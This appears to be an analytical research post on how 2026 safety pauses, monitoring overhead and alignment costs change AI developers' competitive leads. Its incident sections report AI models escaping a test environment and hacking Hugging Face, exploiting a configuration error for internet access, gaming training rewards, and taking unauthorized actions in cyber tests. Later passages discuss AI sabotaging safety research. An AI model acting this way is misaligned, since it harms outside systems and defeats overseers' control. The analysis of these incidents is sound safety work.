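In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then checked the other jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended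 for release. RL is the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this run was for future versions of Astra, its next flagship model, and restarted on August 28. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates OpenAI's announcement of the hack to July 21, 38 days earlier. The run slipped by about 38 days if it had been due to start right after the announcement, or by about two weeks if it had been due to start in mid-August.

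On August 7, OpenAI also slowed work on Astra itself because the model might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the release timing had been unclear, so outsiders have no planned date to compare with the actual one. But OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, so the August 7 slowdown delayed the release by at most 27 days, and everything OpenAI did after July 21 delayed it by at most 44 days. These limits don't apply to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, which OpenAI at first planned to give only to a group of testers.

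Some of the slowdown will outlast the pause. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and evaluations in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If monitoring covered all of a developer's compute, the compute formula would give a delay of 20 days at g = 30, which is longer than the pause. If it covered a fifth, the delay would be four days (calculated).

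### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Internal use of its frontier models resumed the same day, so the pause may also have slowed research unrelated to training them.

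During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. OpenAI would probably have had to do some of this work eventually, so the pause may have brought it forward rather than added to it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published two months later, OpenAI says the pause did hurt it competitively.

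On September 28, during this pause, OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns.

Shelving a finished model affects a lead differently from pausing training. Suppose a developer shelves a model in October and releases a better one in January, on the originally planned date. Its released models fall up to three months behind where they would have been, but it recovers that loss in January. Some of the loss becomes permanent only if fixing the shelved model takes people or chips away from the January one.

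### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's smallest loss is also the easiest to measure. In February 2026, it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its training. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and added excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier saved version and lost three days of RL training, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). The total delay was three days plus however long it took to change the training tasks.

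In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments (the tasks and scoring rules its models train on) for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and fixed those before using them again. Training itself may have continued during the freeze. Better environments may also have made later training more productive, which would make up for some of the month.

That spring, Anthropic also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. This probably delayed Anthropic's products more than its models, though some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security.

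The longest hold was on the release of Mythos. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The release record makes this plausible. Suppose Anthropic could have released Mythos on March 1, with about the same ECI score as Claude Fable 5, which came out on June 9. OpenAI's first model with a higher score than Fable 5 came out on April 23, so Anthropic would have been 53 days ahead instead of 47 days behind. The hold would therefore have shortened its released lead by 100 days.

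Both assumptions are uncertain. Epoch's July table has no score for Mythos, and Anthropic was still training Mythos Preview in February, so the model may not have been ready by March 1. Anthropic could also use it internally during the hold, so its internal lead probably shrank much less.

In August, Anthropic paused some training after Claude models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during cyber tests. Nolan (2026) describes this as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, along with some cyber evaluations. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reports. Some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

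On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining by at least six weeks. He says no safety incident prompted the delay. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, but it still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to customers on November 9.

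### Subtracting the rival's delay

The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped. To find the effect on the lead between them, we have to subtract one delay from the other:

lead lost = own delay − rival's delay over the same period

A negative result means the lead grew. If each pause delayed the company's next model by its full length, and Anthropic's "several weeks" meant three, then OpenAI was delayed by 14 days and Anthropic by 21. OpenAI therefore gained seven days on Anthropic despite its own pause.

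Other assumptions are just as reasonable. OpenAI's next model may have depended on the large RL run, which could have slipped by up to 38 days. Anthropic paused only some of its RL environments, so its delay may have been closer to one week than three. The table shows how the calculated result changes under these assumptions.

| Assumed OpenAI delay | Assumed Anthropic delay | Effect on OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic |
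|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21 days | Gains 7 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | Loses 7 days |
| 38 days | 21 days | Loses 17 days |
| 38 days | 7 days | Loses 31 days |

The public record isn't enough to tell which company gained on the other. The differences are also large, given that the two companies were at most seven weeks apart on released models in the first half of the year.

A rival that kept working has no delay to offset a lab's own, so in the first row OpenAI loses 14 days to such a rival and Anthropic loses 21. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers don't slow down and the six-week pretraining delay holds up Anthropic's next model for its full length, the delay would use up 12–23% of a lead of that size (calculated).

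The subtraction also requires knowing about the rival's pauses, and companies may disclose them late or not at all. Anthropic described its April freeze in a post at the end of August, so anyone who estimated its position in May would have missed the freeze. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the pretraining delay first appeared in the risk section of the company's stock-market filing on October 26, more than a month before Amodei's essay.

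### Can scores and release dates show the delay?

If a pause delayed a company's models, the company's scores should be lower than they would have been without the pause. The table shows the drop to expect if each pause delayed models by its full length, calculated from Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year.

| Pause or hold | Length | Expected drop in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rollback of Mythos Preview training | 3 days | 0.1 |
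| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's summer RL pause | 14 days | 0.5 |
| Anthropic's pause of higher-risk RL environments | 21 days (assumed) | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run | Up to 38 days | Up to 1.5 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days | At least 1.6 |
| Anthropic's hold on releasing Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7, on released models only |

Scores are uncertain by about three points in each direction, so only the Mythos hold is long enough for its effect to exceed that margin. Even that effect would be hard to identify, because a new model can easily score a few points above or below the trend for other reasons.

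Release dates are no clearer. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9. The wait between releases fell from 84 days to 69 after the August pause, but this doesn't mean the pause saved time. Fable 5.2 may have been a smaller improvement, or Anthropic may have wanted it out before its shares started trading ten days later. The pretraining delay will take longer to appear in release dates, because the delayed model still has to go through pretraining, later training and testing before release.

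An ideal test would compare OpenAI with an identical company that did not pause. Anthropic is the closest substitute, but it paused in the same month, partly in response to the same events. Google and Meta are also imperfect comparisons, because KTVU's timeline lists hacks by both companies' models, and either company may have slowed down without announcing it.

It is also unclear what OpenAI would have done without a pause. thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is sometimes forced into decisions in ways that aren't obvious, and the same could be true of OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack. If it had carried on unchanged, its models might have attacked someone else, and the government or a court might have stopped its training for much longer. Compared with that, a two-week pause could have saved time.

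The companies' own descriptions of the cost, such as OpenAI's "great cost and delays to frontier research", are hard to use. Both companies want credit for caution and would like their rivals to face similar limits, which gives them a reason to emphasize the cost. But they also have a reason to play it down, to reassure investors that they are not falling behind.

Better evidence would come from inside the companies. A developer could save its training schedule before a pause, record which jobs stopped, and later compare the planned dates with the actual ones. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who could check the comparison without making the schedule public.

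## Does a month keep its value when AI speeds up research?

The progress a developer makes in a month can change. Suppose a leader and its follower each gain 1.2 ECI points a month, close to the recent trend, and the follower is three months, or 3.6 points, behind. AI then triples the leader's pace. If the follower's pace also triples three months later, when it reaches the capability the leader had at the start of its speedup, the follower is still three months behind, but the gap has tripled to 10.8 points.

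The follower may also speed up sooner, or not at all. The table shows the two companies' calculated positions a year after the leader speeds up.

| When the follower's pace triples | Capability gap | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader's | 3.6 points | 1 month | 1 month |
| Three months after the leader's | 10.8 points | 3 months | 3 months |
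| Never | 32.4 points | 9 months | 27 months |

In the first row, faster research shortens the lead. Both companies might speed up on the same day if they used the same AI tools, and the follower would then cover the old 3.6-point gap in one month instead of three. A simultaneous speed-up is less likely if the leader keeps its best tools to itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes Anthropic's recent speed-up to internal models that finished training between July and October 2026, which rivals couldn't use.

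### Extra compute against extra waiting

Faster research shortens the delay caused by some alignment measures. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, and the compute formula gives a delay of 3.1 months for a safety measure that doubles the compute a model needs. If algorithmic progress alone then triples in speed, the developer makes three years of algorithmic gains in one, so efficiency grows 27-fold a year (3 × 3 × 3) and effective compute 135-fold. The same measure then causes a delay of only 1.7 months.

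A two-month evaluation that holds up all other work still takes two months when research speeds up, but the growth in effective compute that the developer forgoes in that time rises from 1.6-fold to 2.3-fold. Before the speed-up, the evaluation takes less time than doubling the compute, and afterwards it takes more. A developer whose research is accelerating therefore has a reason to prefer safety measures that use extra chips over measures that hold up other work.

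The 1.7-month figure assumes that physical compute keeps growing fivefold, the faster pace lasts for the whole delay, and the safety measure still only doubles the compute requirement. It also assumes that the safer system benefits from every new algorithm. A developer that rejects some algorithms because it couldn't monitor the result would catch up more slowly. If AI agents are causing the speed-up, a safety measure that restricts them would also slow the growth that the formula assumes.

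When only the leader has sped up, each month of delay takes more than a month off its lead. Suppose the leader gains 2.4 points a month and its rival 1.2. If the leader stops for two months, it loses 4.8 points of progress. The rival needs four months to gain that many, so the forward-looking lead shrinks by four months. Similarly, the leader can recover a two-point capability loss in 0.8 months, but the loss takes 1.7 months off its lead, because the rival needs that long to gain two points (all calculated). In each case, the lead lost in months is the number of points lost divided by the rival's monthly gain.

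### Has research already sped up?

AI progress became faster around 2024. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* reports that a 2026 revision with longer tasks found growth of about tenfold a year since 2024, or a doubling every 3.6 months (calculated). In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and checked which better predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

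That could have been a one-time change of pace. Since then, the highest ECI score of any released model has risen steadily by 14–15 points a year. We can't tell from time horizons whether a second acceleration has begun, because recent estimates are too imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

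The best evidence of a recent change comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers from August to October 2026. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusions. Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

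The estimate includes unreleased models, which may explain why Epoch's public trend looks steady. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

Anthropic's position changed within three months. Its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold of AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress, a day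 after judging that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. The announcement is partly a forecast because, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models.

The twofold figure warrants caution. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it. ETV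 Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

Data from other companies point to slower gains on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time. From June to October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than the forecasts and extrapolations from METR's horizons had implied. Task length is different from the speed of a company's research, so this doesn't refute METR's estimate, but it suggests that benchmark gains overstate what AI adds to messier work.

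Estimates of individual productivity are much higher than estimates of company progress. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

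Research also needs chips, so doubling every researcher's output doesn't double the pace. If staff account for a third of research spending, the earlier formula for diverted resources gives an exponent of 0.33. Doubling researchers' output would then speed up research by a factor of 1.26, and a 12-fold increase would speed it up by a factor of 2.3 (calculated). The second result is close to METR's estimate, but the polls are too unreliable for the match to count as confirmation.

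Whether the pace will keep rising depends on the returns to research, or how much better software eventually gets when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, better software would itself add research effort, so returns above 1 would make the pace rise and returns below 1 would make it fall. Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, so we can't tell from their estimate whether the pace will rise or fall. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

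METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic would halve the conversions based on past trends. Doubling the compute requirement would set the company back 1.2 months instead of 2.4. The delay would be 0.8 months if the true speed-up is 3, and 1.9 months if it is 1.3. One ECI point would be worth about 13 days instead of 26. If Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay held up all its progress, the company would lose as much progress as it used to make in 12 weeks (all calculated). No comparable measurement exists for other developers, so the older rates are still the better starting point for them.

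### When the required safety spending changes with capability

The conversions so far treat an alignment cost as a fixed percentage. Owen Cotton-Barratt instead describes a safety tax function, in which the amount of work needed to keep a technology safe depends on how capable the technology is. He measures safety and capability work in the same unit, such as researcher-months, so a 10% safety tax means one researcher-month on safety for every ten on capability.

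The shape of the function depends on the problem. Once builders have fire-resistant materials, they can use them in larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security needs continual work because every advance in computing creates new weaknesses. Many problems mix the two, so the tax peaks when a large effort is needed and then settles at a lower, permanent level. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

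A permanent safety burden can eliminate a lead that would outlast a short peak. Suppose one developer permanently diverts 10% of its resources to safety, while another diverts half for a three-month peak and nothing otherwise. If research speed falls in proportion, the first developer loses 1.2 months every year and the second loses 1.5 months once. A two-month lead would shrink to half a month after the peak, but the permanent burden would use it up in 20 months (calculated). Rivals would also have less to agree to, since a joint slowdown covering the peak would need to last only three months.

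The peak covers a range of capability, not a set period of time, so AI reaches it sooner when research is faster. The effect on the delay depends on whether safety work speeds up too. In this example, the peak requires safety work equal to 1.5 months of the developer's full effort. If all research becomes three times as fast, that work takes half a month. If only capability research speeds up that much, the safety work still takes 1.5 months, and the developer forgoes three times as much progress as before.

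Nobody has measured this function for AI. Cotton-Barratt notes that the spending required also depends on how much risk people will accept, and that different levels of risk may require very different amounts of spending when a problem is poorly understood.

### Spending a lead early or late

The AI2040 alignment roadmap recommends that a leading company save most of its lead for a late pause. By default, the pause would start when AI systems are just capable enough to take over the management of AI development and safety from people, provided they are also sufficiently aligned. Safety research would continue throughout, and only capability work would pause. The main argument is that AI will by then speed up safety work far more than it does today, so each month of pause will achieve more. Researchers could also study more powerful systems directly instead of guessing how they will behave.

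The gain from waiting depends on how much AI speeds up safety work compared with capability work. One of the roadmap's authors estimates that if AI multiplies capability researchers' labour by some factor, it multiplies safety work by that factor to the power 0.6. The exponent is below 1 mainly because safety research is less well understood and harder to check. By this rule, safety work goes 1.9 times as fast when AI speeds up capability labour threefold, and 5.1 times as fast when the speedup is 15-fold.

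Human checking could reduce the benefit much further. If checking is a quarter of safety work and AI speeds up only the rest, safety work can go at most four times as fast, however capable the AI becomes. The table shows how much safety work a three-month pause would achieve, measured in months of work without AI help (calculated).

| How safety work speeds up | Pause when AI speeds up capability labour 3-fold | Pause when AI speeds up capability labour 15-fold |
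|---|---|---|
| By the roadmap author's rule | 5.8 months | 15.2 months |
| A quarter of the work is human checking at today's speed | 6.0 months | 10.0 months |
| Half of the work is human checking at today's speed | 4.5 months | 5.6 months |

By the author's rule, waiting makes the pause more than two and a half times as productive. But if half the work is human checking, waiting adds only about one month of work. The roadmap accepts that human understanding will eventually become the limit, and gives this as a reason not to keep scaling beyond the proposed pause.

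The case for waiting also assumes that the company can control its AI systems until the pause begins. Sceptics think that an AI able to do the hard parts of safety research would already be too dangerous to trust. If such an AI secretly sabotaged the research, a high multiplier would be worthless, and false results might reassure the company. The roadmap mentions slowing down earlier as an option if control methods stop working before the planned pause. But according to the roadmap, the company would probably minimize overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control at that stage to have more time later to make the handover to AI safe. A company with a large lead could pause earlier and still have time for the later work, though the roadmap describes such a lead as unlikely.

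Faster research also leaves less time in each iteration to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one, as Rodriguez warns in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic, for example, waits 14 days before using a new model for research. That wait would take up about 12% of the time between models if a new one came every four months, but a third if one came every six weeks (calculated). A company that wanted to avoid the delay would be under more pressure to shorten the check just as its models became more dangerous.

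When security is poor, the leader can slow down early and lose little of its lead, because a rival that relies on stealing its models and methods slows down too. The roadmap suggests that US companies in this position might match the pace China could manage on its own. If the rival makes its own discoveries, an early pause uses up lead that the leader may need later.

A company gains nothing by delaying tasks that AI can't speed up. If human checking takes three months whether it's done now or later, the company can shorten the pause at the end by doing some of the checking early, alongside its other work. This works only for checks whose results will still apply to later models. A check of one particular model has to wait until that model exists.

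## How much of a measured lead can a developer spend?

A developer with a measured lead of four months can use for safety work only the part it can give up and still be ahead when it needs to be, which may be less than four months. It may need to be ahead years from now, when someone first builds a system capable of great harm, and today's lead is only a rough guide to the lead it will have then.

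Two leads of the same length can also leave different amounts of time for safety. Suppose two companies would both reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months. If one speeds up and will get there in 20, it has a four-month lead. If export controls instead delay the other to month 28, the lead is also four months. Either way, the leader can spend four months studying a nearly dangerous system. But if it uses its whole lead, somebody reaches the dangerous level in month 24 in the first case and in month 28 in the second. A leader that speeds up may also alarm its rival into hurrying, or show it which methods work.

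### Chips, secret methods and early starts

Suppose a leader stops all capability research for two months but keeps buying chips as fast as its rival does. It will still have those chips when research resumes, so how much of its lead it permanently loses depends on what the lead consists of. The simplest estimate, a loss of two months, assumes that the leader makes no progress of any kind during the pause.

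If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, a four-month lead requires 3.1 times the rival's effective compute. If that advantage comes entirely from chips, the leader still has 3.1 times as many after the pause, but the rival has made two more months of algorithmic progress. The leader can regain its full four months if the rival's new methods become public and it adopts them, but its lead recovers to only 2.9 months if they stay secret.

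The advantage might instead be a secret training method that makes the same chips 3.1 times as productive. The lead again recovers to 2.9 months if the method stays secret, but it disappears if the rival learns the method, with or without a pause. Such a lead is hard to plan around because it can end at any time.

Finally, the leader may have started its current training run four months earlier, with the same chips and methods as its rival. Pausing that run for two months takes two months off the lead, and the two developers may begin the next generation with neither ahead.

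| Source of a four-month lead | Lead after a two-month pause if both sides keep their secrets | Lead if methods spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 times as many chips | 2.9 months | 4 months |
| Methods 3.1 times as efficient | 2.9 months | None |
| Earlier start on the current model | 2 months | 2 months |

These figures are calculated from fivefold annual growth in chips and sixfold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The first two rows apply once the leader has trained a new model on its larger stock of chips. Until then, its lead in finished models is two months shorter. The recovery also carries a risk because the leader has 31% more chips after the pause than before it (calculated), so its next model may be a bigger jump in capability, leaving less chance to find problems at intermediate levels.

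Real leads come from a mixture of compute and algorithms. Anthropic attributes the US lead over China mainly to chips, and cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. At thirtyfold annual growth, an 11-fold advantage equals 8.5 months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12–24 months, which would require a 30- to 900-fold advantage, so US methods would also have to be 3 to 80 times as efficient as Chinese ones (calculated). Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to lead to better algorithms, because developers with more compute can run more experiments. But the upper end of its range looks very optimistic unless Chinese compute also grows much more slowly than American compute.

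### What leaks while the leader waits

Redwood Research notes that a leader's advances reach its rivals through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. Research meant to lengthen the lead therefore also helps the rivals, which leaves less extra lead to spend. Redwood raises this as a limit on the otherwise attractive idea that a more capable developer should be willing to spend more on safety if each extra bit of speed is worth less to it than the last.

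Distillation is the best-publicised kind of leak. Anthropic says that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from US models and train on them. It cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation the "back door" that the country's labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said distillation spared the labs from building their own data pipelines. OpenAI has also seen more attempts to misuse its models, including by groups that want to distill them, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

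Both companies are interested parties, since they sell the models that rivals are copying. September's accusation by three US security agencies adds weight to the claim that distillation is happening, but none of these accounts gives the number of months it saves a follower. The effect of distillation is also hard to separate from that of access to chips. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close partly by smuggling US chips and renting them in data centres abroad, and that distillation still needs a minimum amount of compute.

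A developer can slow distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but this doesn't fully protect its lead. Staff who change jobs still take their knowledge with them, and anyone who steals the model's weights has the whole model at once. If a rival could steal each new model within a month, the leader's usable lead over that rival would be about a month, even if public rankings showed a longer one.

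### A rival that slows down too

A follower that depends on the leader's results can't keep up its pace if the leader stops producing them. Suppose a leader with a four-month lead has been gaining 1.2 ECI points a month, then halves its pace for safety reasons. An independent rival still gaining 1.2 points a month catches up after eight months. A rival that only copies the leader, always with a four-month delay, keeps its old pace for four months and then also slows by half. The gap shrinks from 4.8 points to 2.4, but the lead is still four months (calculated).

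The roadmap's argument that an early slowdown would barely reduce the lead therefore applies only if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked US models and methods, and if the US companies coordinate with each other. Without coordination, a US competitor with its own research programme would not slow down when the leader did.

A complete stop is riskier than a slowdown. If the same leader stops for six months, the copying rival catches up after four months and stays level for the remaining two. The four-month lead returns after the leader restarts, because the rival again needs four months to copy each advance. But if the rival can also gain 0.3 points a month by itself, it will be 0.6 points ahead when the leader restarts (calculated). It might also use those two months to build up its own research, and then the old lead would not fully return.

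Nobody has measured how much of any follower's progress comes from copying, so a leader that slows down can't be sure its rival would slow down too. The leader also has a motive to believe that rivals succeed only by copying it. It could test this belief by slowing down and checking whether the follower's scores flatten a few months later, but scores are so noisy that the slowdown would have to last several months to give a clear answer.

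### Keeping some of the lead in reserve

In the roadmap, a leading company would use most of its lead on the late pause, but not all of it. The AI systems that take over afterwards need the rest to carefully build safer and more capable successors while competitors are still racing.

How much of a lead the developer needs depends on how much alignment slows development after the handover. If the AI systems find a solution that adds little delay at any level of capability, the developer can give it to its competitors, who have little reason to refuse it. If the solution still adds a long delay, competitors in a hurry won't use it. The developer then has to stay ahead despite a delay that its competitors avoid, or stop them, for instance through regulation.

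The roadmap doesn't quantify the reserve, but a rough estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose safety measures slow the leader by 20% after the handover, and regulators need 12 months to bind its competitors. The leader needs a reserve of 2.4 months to cover the time it loses, so a company with a six-month lead can spend at most 3.6 months on the pause. If the slowdown is only 5%, the reserve falls to 0.6 months and the company can spend up to 5.4. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a plan in which a leading company relies on a lead of two to nine months. At the lower end of that range, a reserve of 2.4 months would exceed the whole lead.

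These calculations assume that nobody's research speeds up. If the leader's AI systems triple its pace and the rival's pace stays the same, the leader pulls further ahead despite the 20% slowdown and may need no reserve. If the rival speeds up first, no realistic reserve would be enough. The roadmap therefore treats the length of the pause as a judgement to revise as evidence arrives. Signs that the AI systems are scheming against their developers would be a reason to lengthen the pause, and signs of strong competition would be a reason to shorten it.

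The developer also needs a margin for error in the measurement. Epoch AI estimates that closed models lead open-weight models by four or six months, depending on what counts as catching up. A company that believed the higher figure and spent four months would have no lead left if the lower figure was right.

A company that doesn't need to finish first doesn't need to keep any of its lead in reserve. The roadmap discusses a leader that stops scaling, lets others overtake it, and puts all its resources into safety methods that the new leader could use. This would also warn governments, and the warning would be believable because the company had given up its lead. The roadmap says it is plausible that a responsible developer should do this, but doubtful that any chief executive would agree to it. The new leader also might not apply the methods properly.

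### Lost revenue, staff and data

A delay can also set a developer back by more than its own length, because revenue from one model helps pay for the next one's chips. Suppose a company releases a model two months late, earns less, and has 10% less compute a year later than it would have had. At thirtyfold growth, the missing compute sets it back another 11 days, for a total of about 2.4 months. If the company ends up with 30% less compute, the extra setback is 1.3 months (calculated). A company with plenty of investors could avoid most of the extra setback by borrowing to cover the lost revenue.

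Researchers who want to work on the strongest models may leave during a long pause. If staff account for a third of research spending, losing a tenth of them slows a developer by about 0.4 months over a year. If they all join a rival of the same size, the rival gains about 0.4 months, so the lead shrinks by about 0.8 months (calculated). The methods they know may matter more than the hours they would have worked. But a company known for pausing might also attract researchers who care about safety.

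The data a developer loses by delaying a release is harder to convert into months of lead time. Customers' use of a model gives its developer training examples and reveals faults that testing missed, and a rival that releases in the meantime gets both. There is no good published conversion rate, but the loss is probably small for a delay of a few weeks.

### Race models and the capability gap

Economists have modelled how much safety the leader of an AI race will choose, given its advantage. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman give each team a capability level and let it choose a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's s is the probability that its system causes no disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own system wins safely, 1 − e if a rival's system does, and 0 after a disaster.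 Here e, for enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

The second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. That is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than (1 − e) × s, its expected payoff from losing. The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ / e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

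A leader's usable lead can be longer than its measured lead if the follower is cautious too. With a capability gap of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With e = 0.4, it chooses 0.5. This uses up more than twice its capability gap, but the leader still wins because the rival also fears a disaster and would have to run a 70% risk of one to overtake it.

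The gap in this model has the same unit as safety, so converting it to months requires knowing how far full safety would set the leader back. If full safety set the leader back ten months, a gap of 0.2 would be a two-month lead, but nobody knows the actual delay.

A later model is less encouraging about small leads. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, describes developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety is highest when one developer can produce performance far more cheaply than the others, and lower when all are evenly matched. A small cost advantage can be worse still, because the followers may see a chance to catch up by giving up safety for performance. A modest subsidy to one developer can therefore make the race more dangerous, while a large enough one makes it safer.

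Both models depend on what the followers believe. A follower that thinks disaster is impossible has no reason to hold back, however dangerous overtaking would be. The models can show which way a lead pushes behaviour, but not how many months of its lead a company can safely use.

### Leads in company policies

Some companies have written rules for adjusting their safety measures to their rivals' progress. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has the clearest rule about a lead. It applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless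 we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant" in months, and leaves both to Anthropic's judgement. The definition of "significant" determines how much of the lead is usable. If a lead stops being significant at three months, a company six months ahead has promised to delay for up to three months. If it stops at one month, the company has promised to delay for up to five.

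The first condition may already apply, since Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The second is much harder to meet, because clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up would be difficult to find. OpenAI was at most seven weeks from Anthropic on released models in the first half of 2026, and outsiders can't see either company's internal models. The promise to delay therefore probably doesn't bind Anthropic now. Under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its six-week pretraining delay shows that it is willing to slow down without being obliged to.

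Another of Anthropic's commitments depends on how safe its rivals are, so it applies even if Anthropic has no lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their safeguards and to delay until it does.

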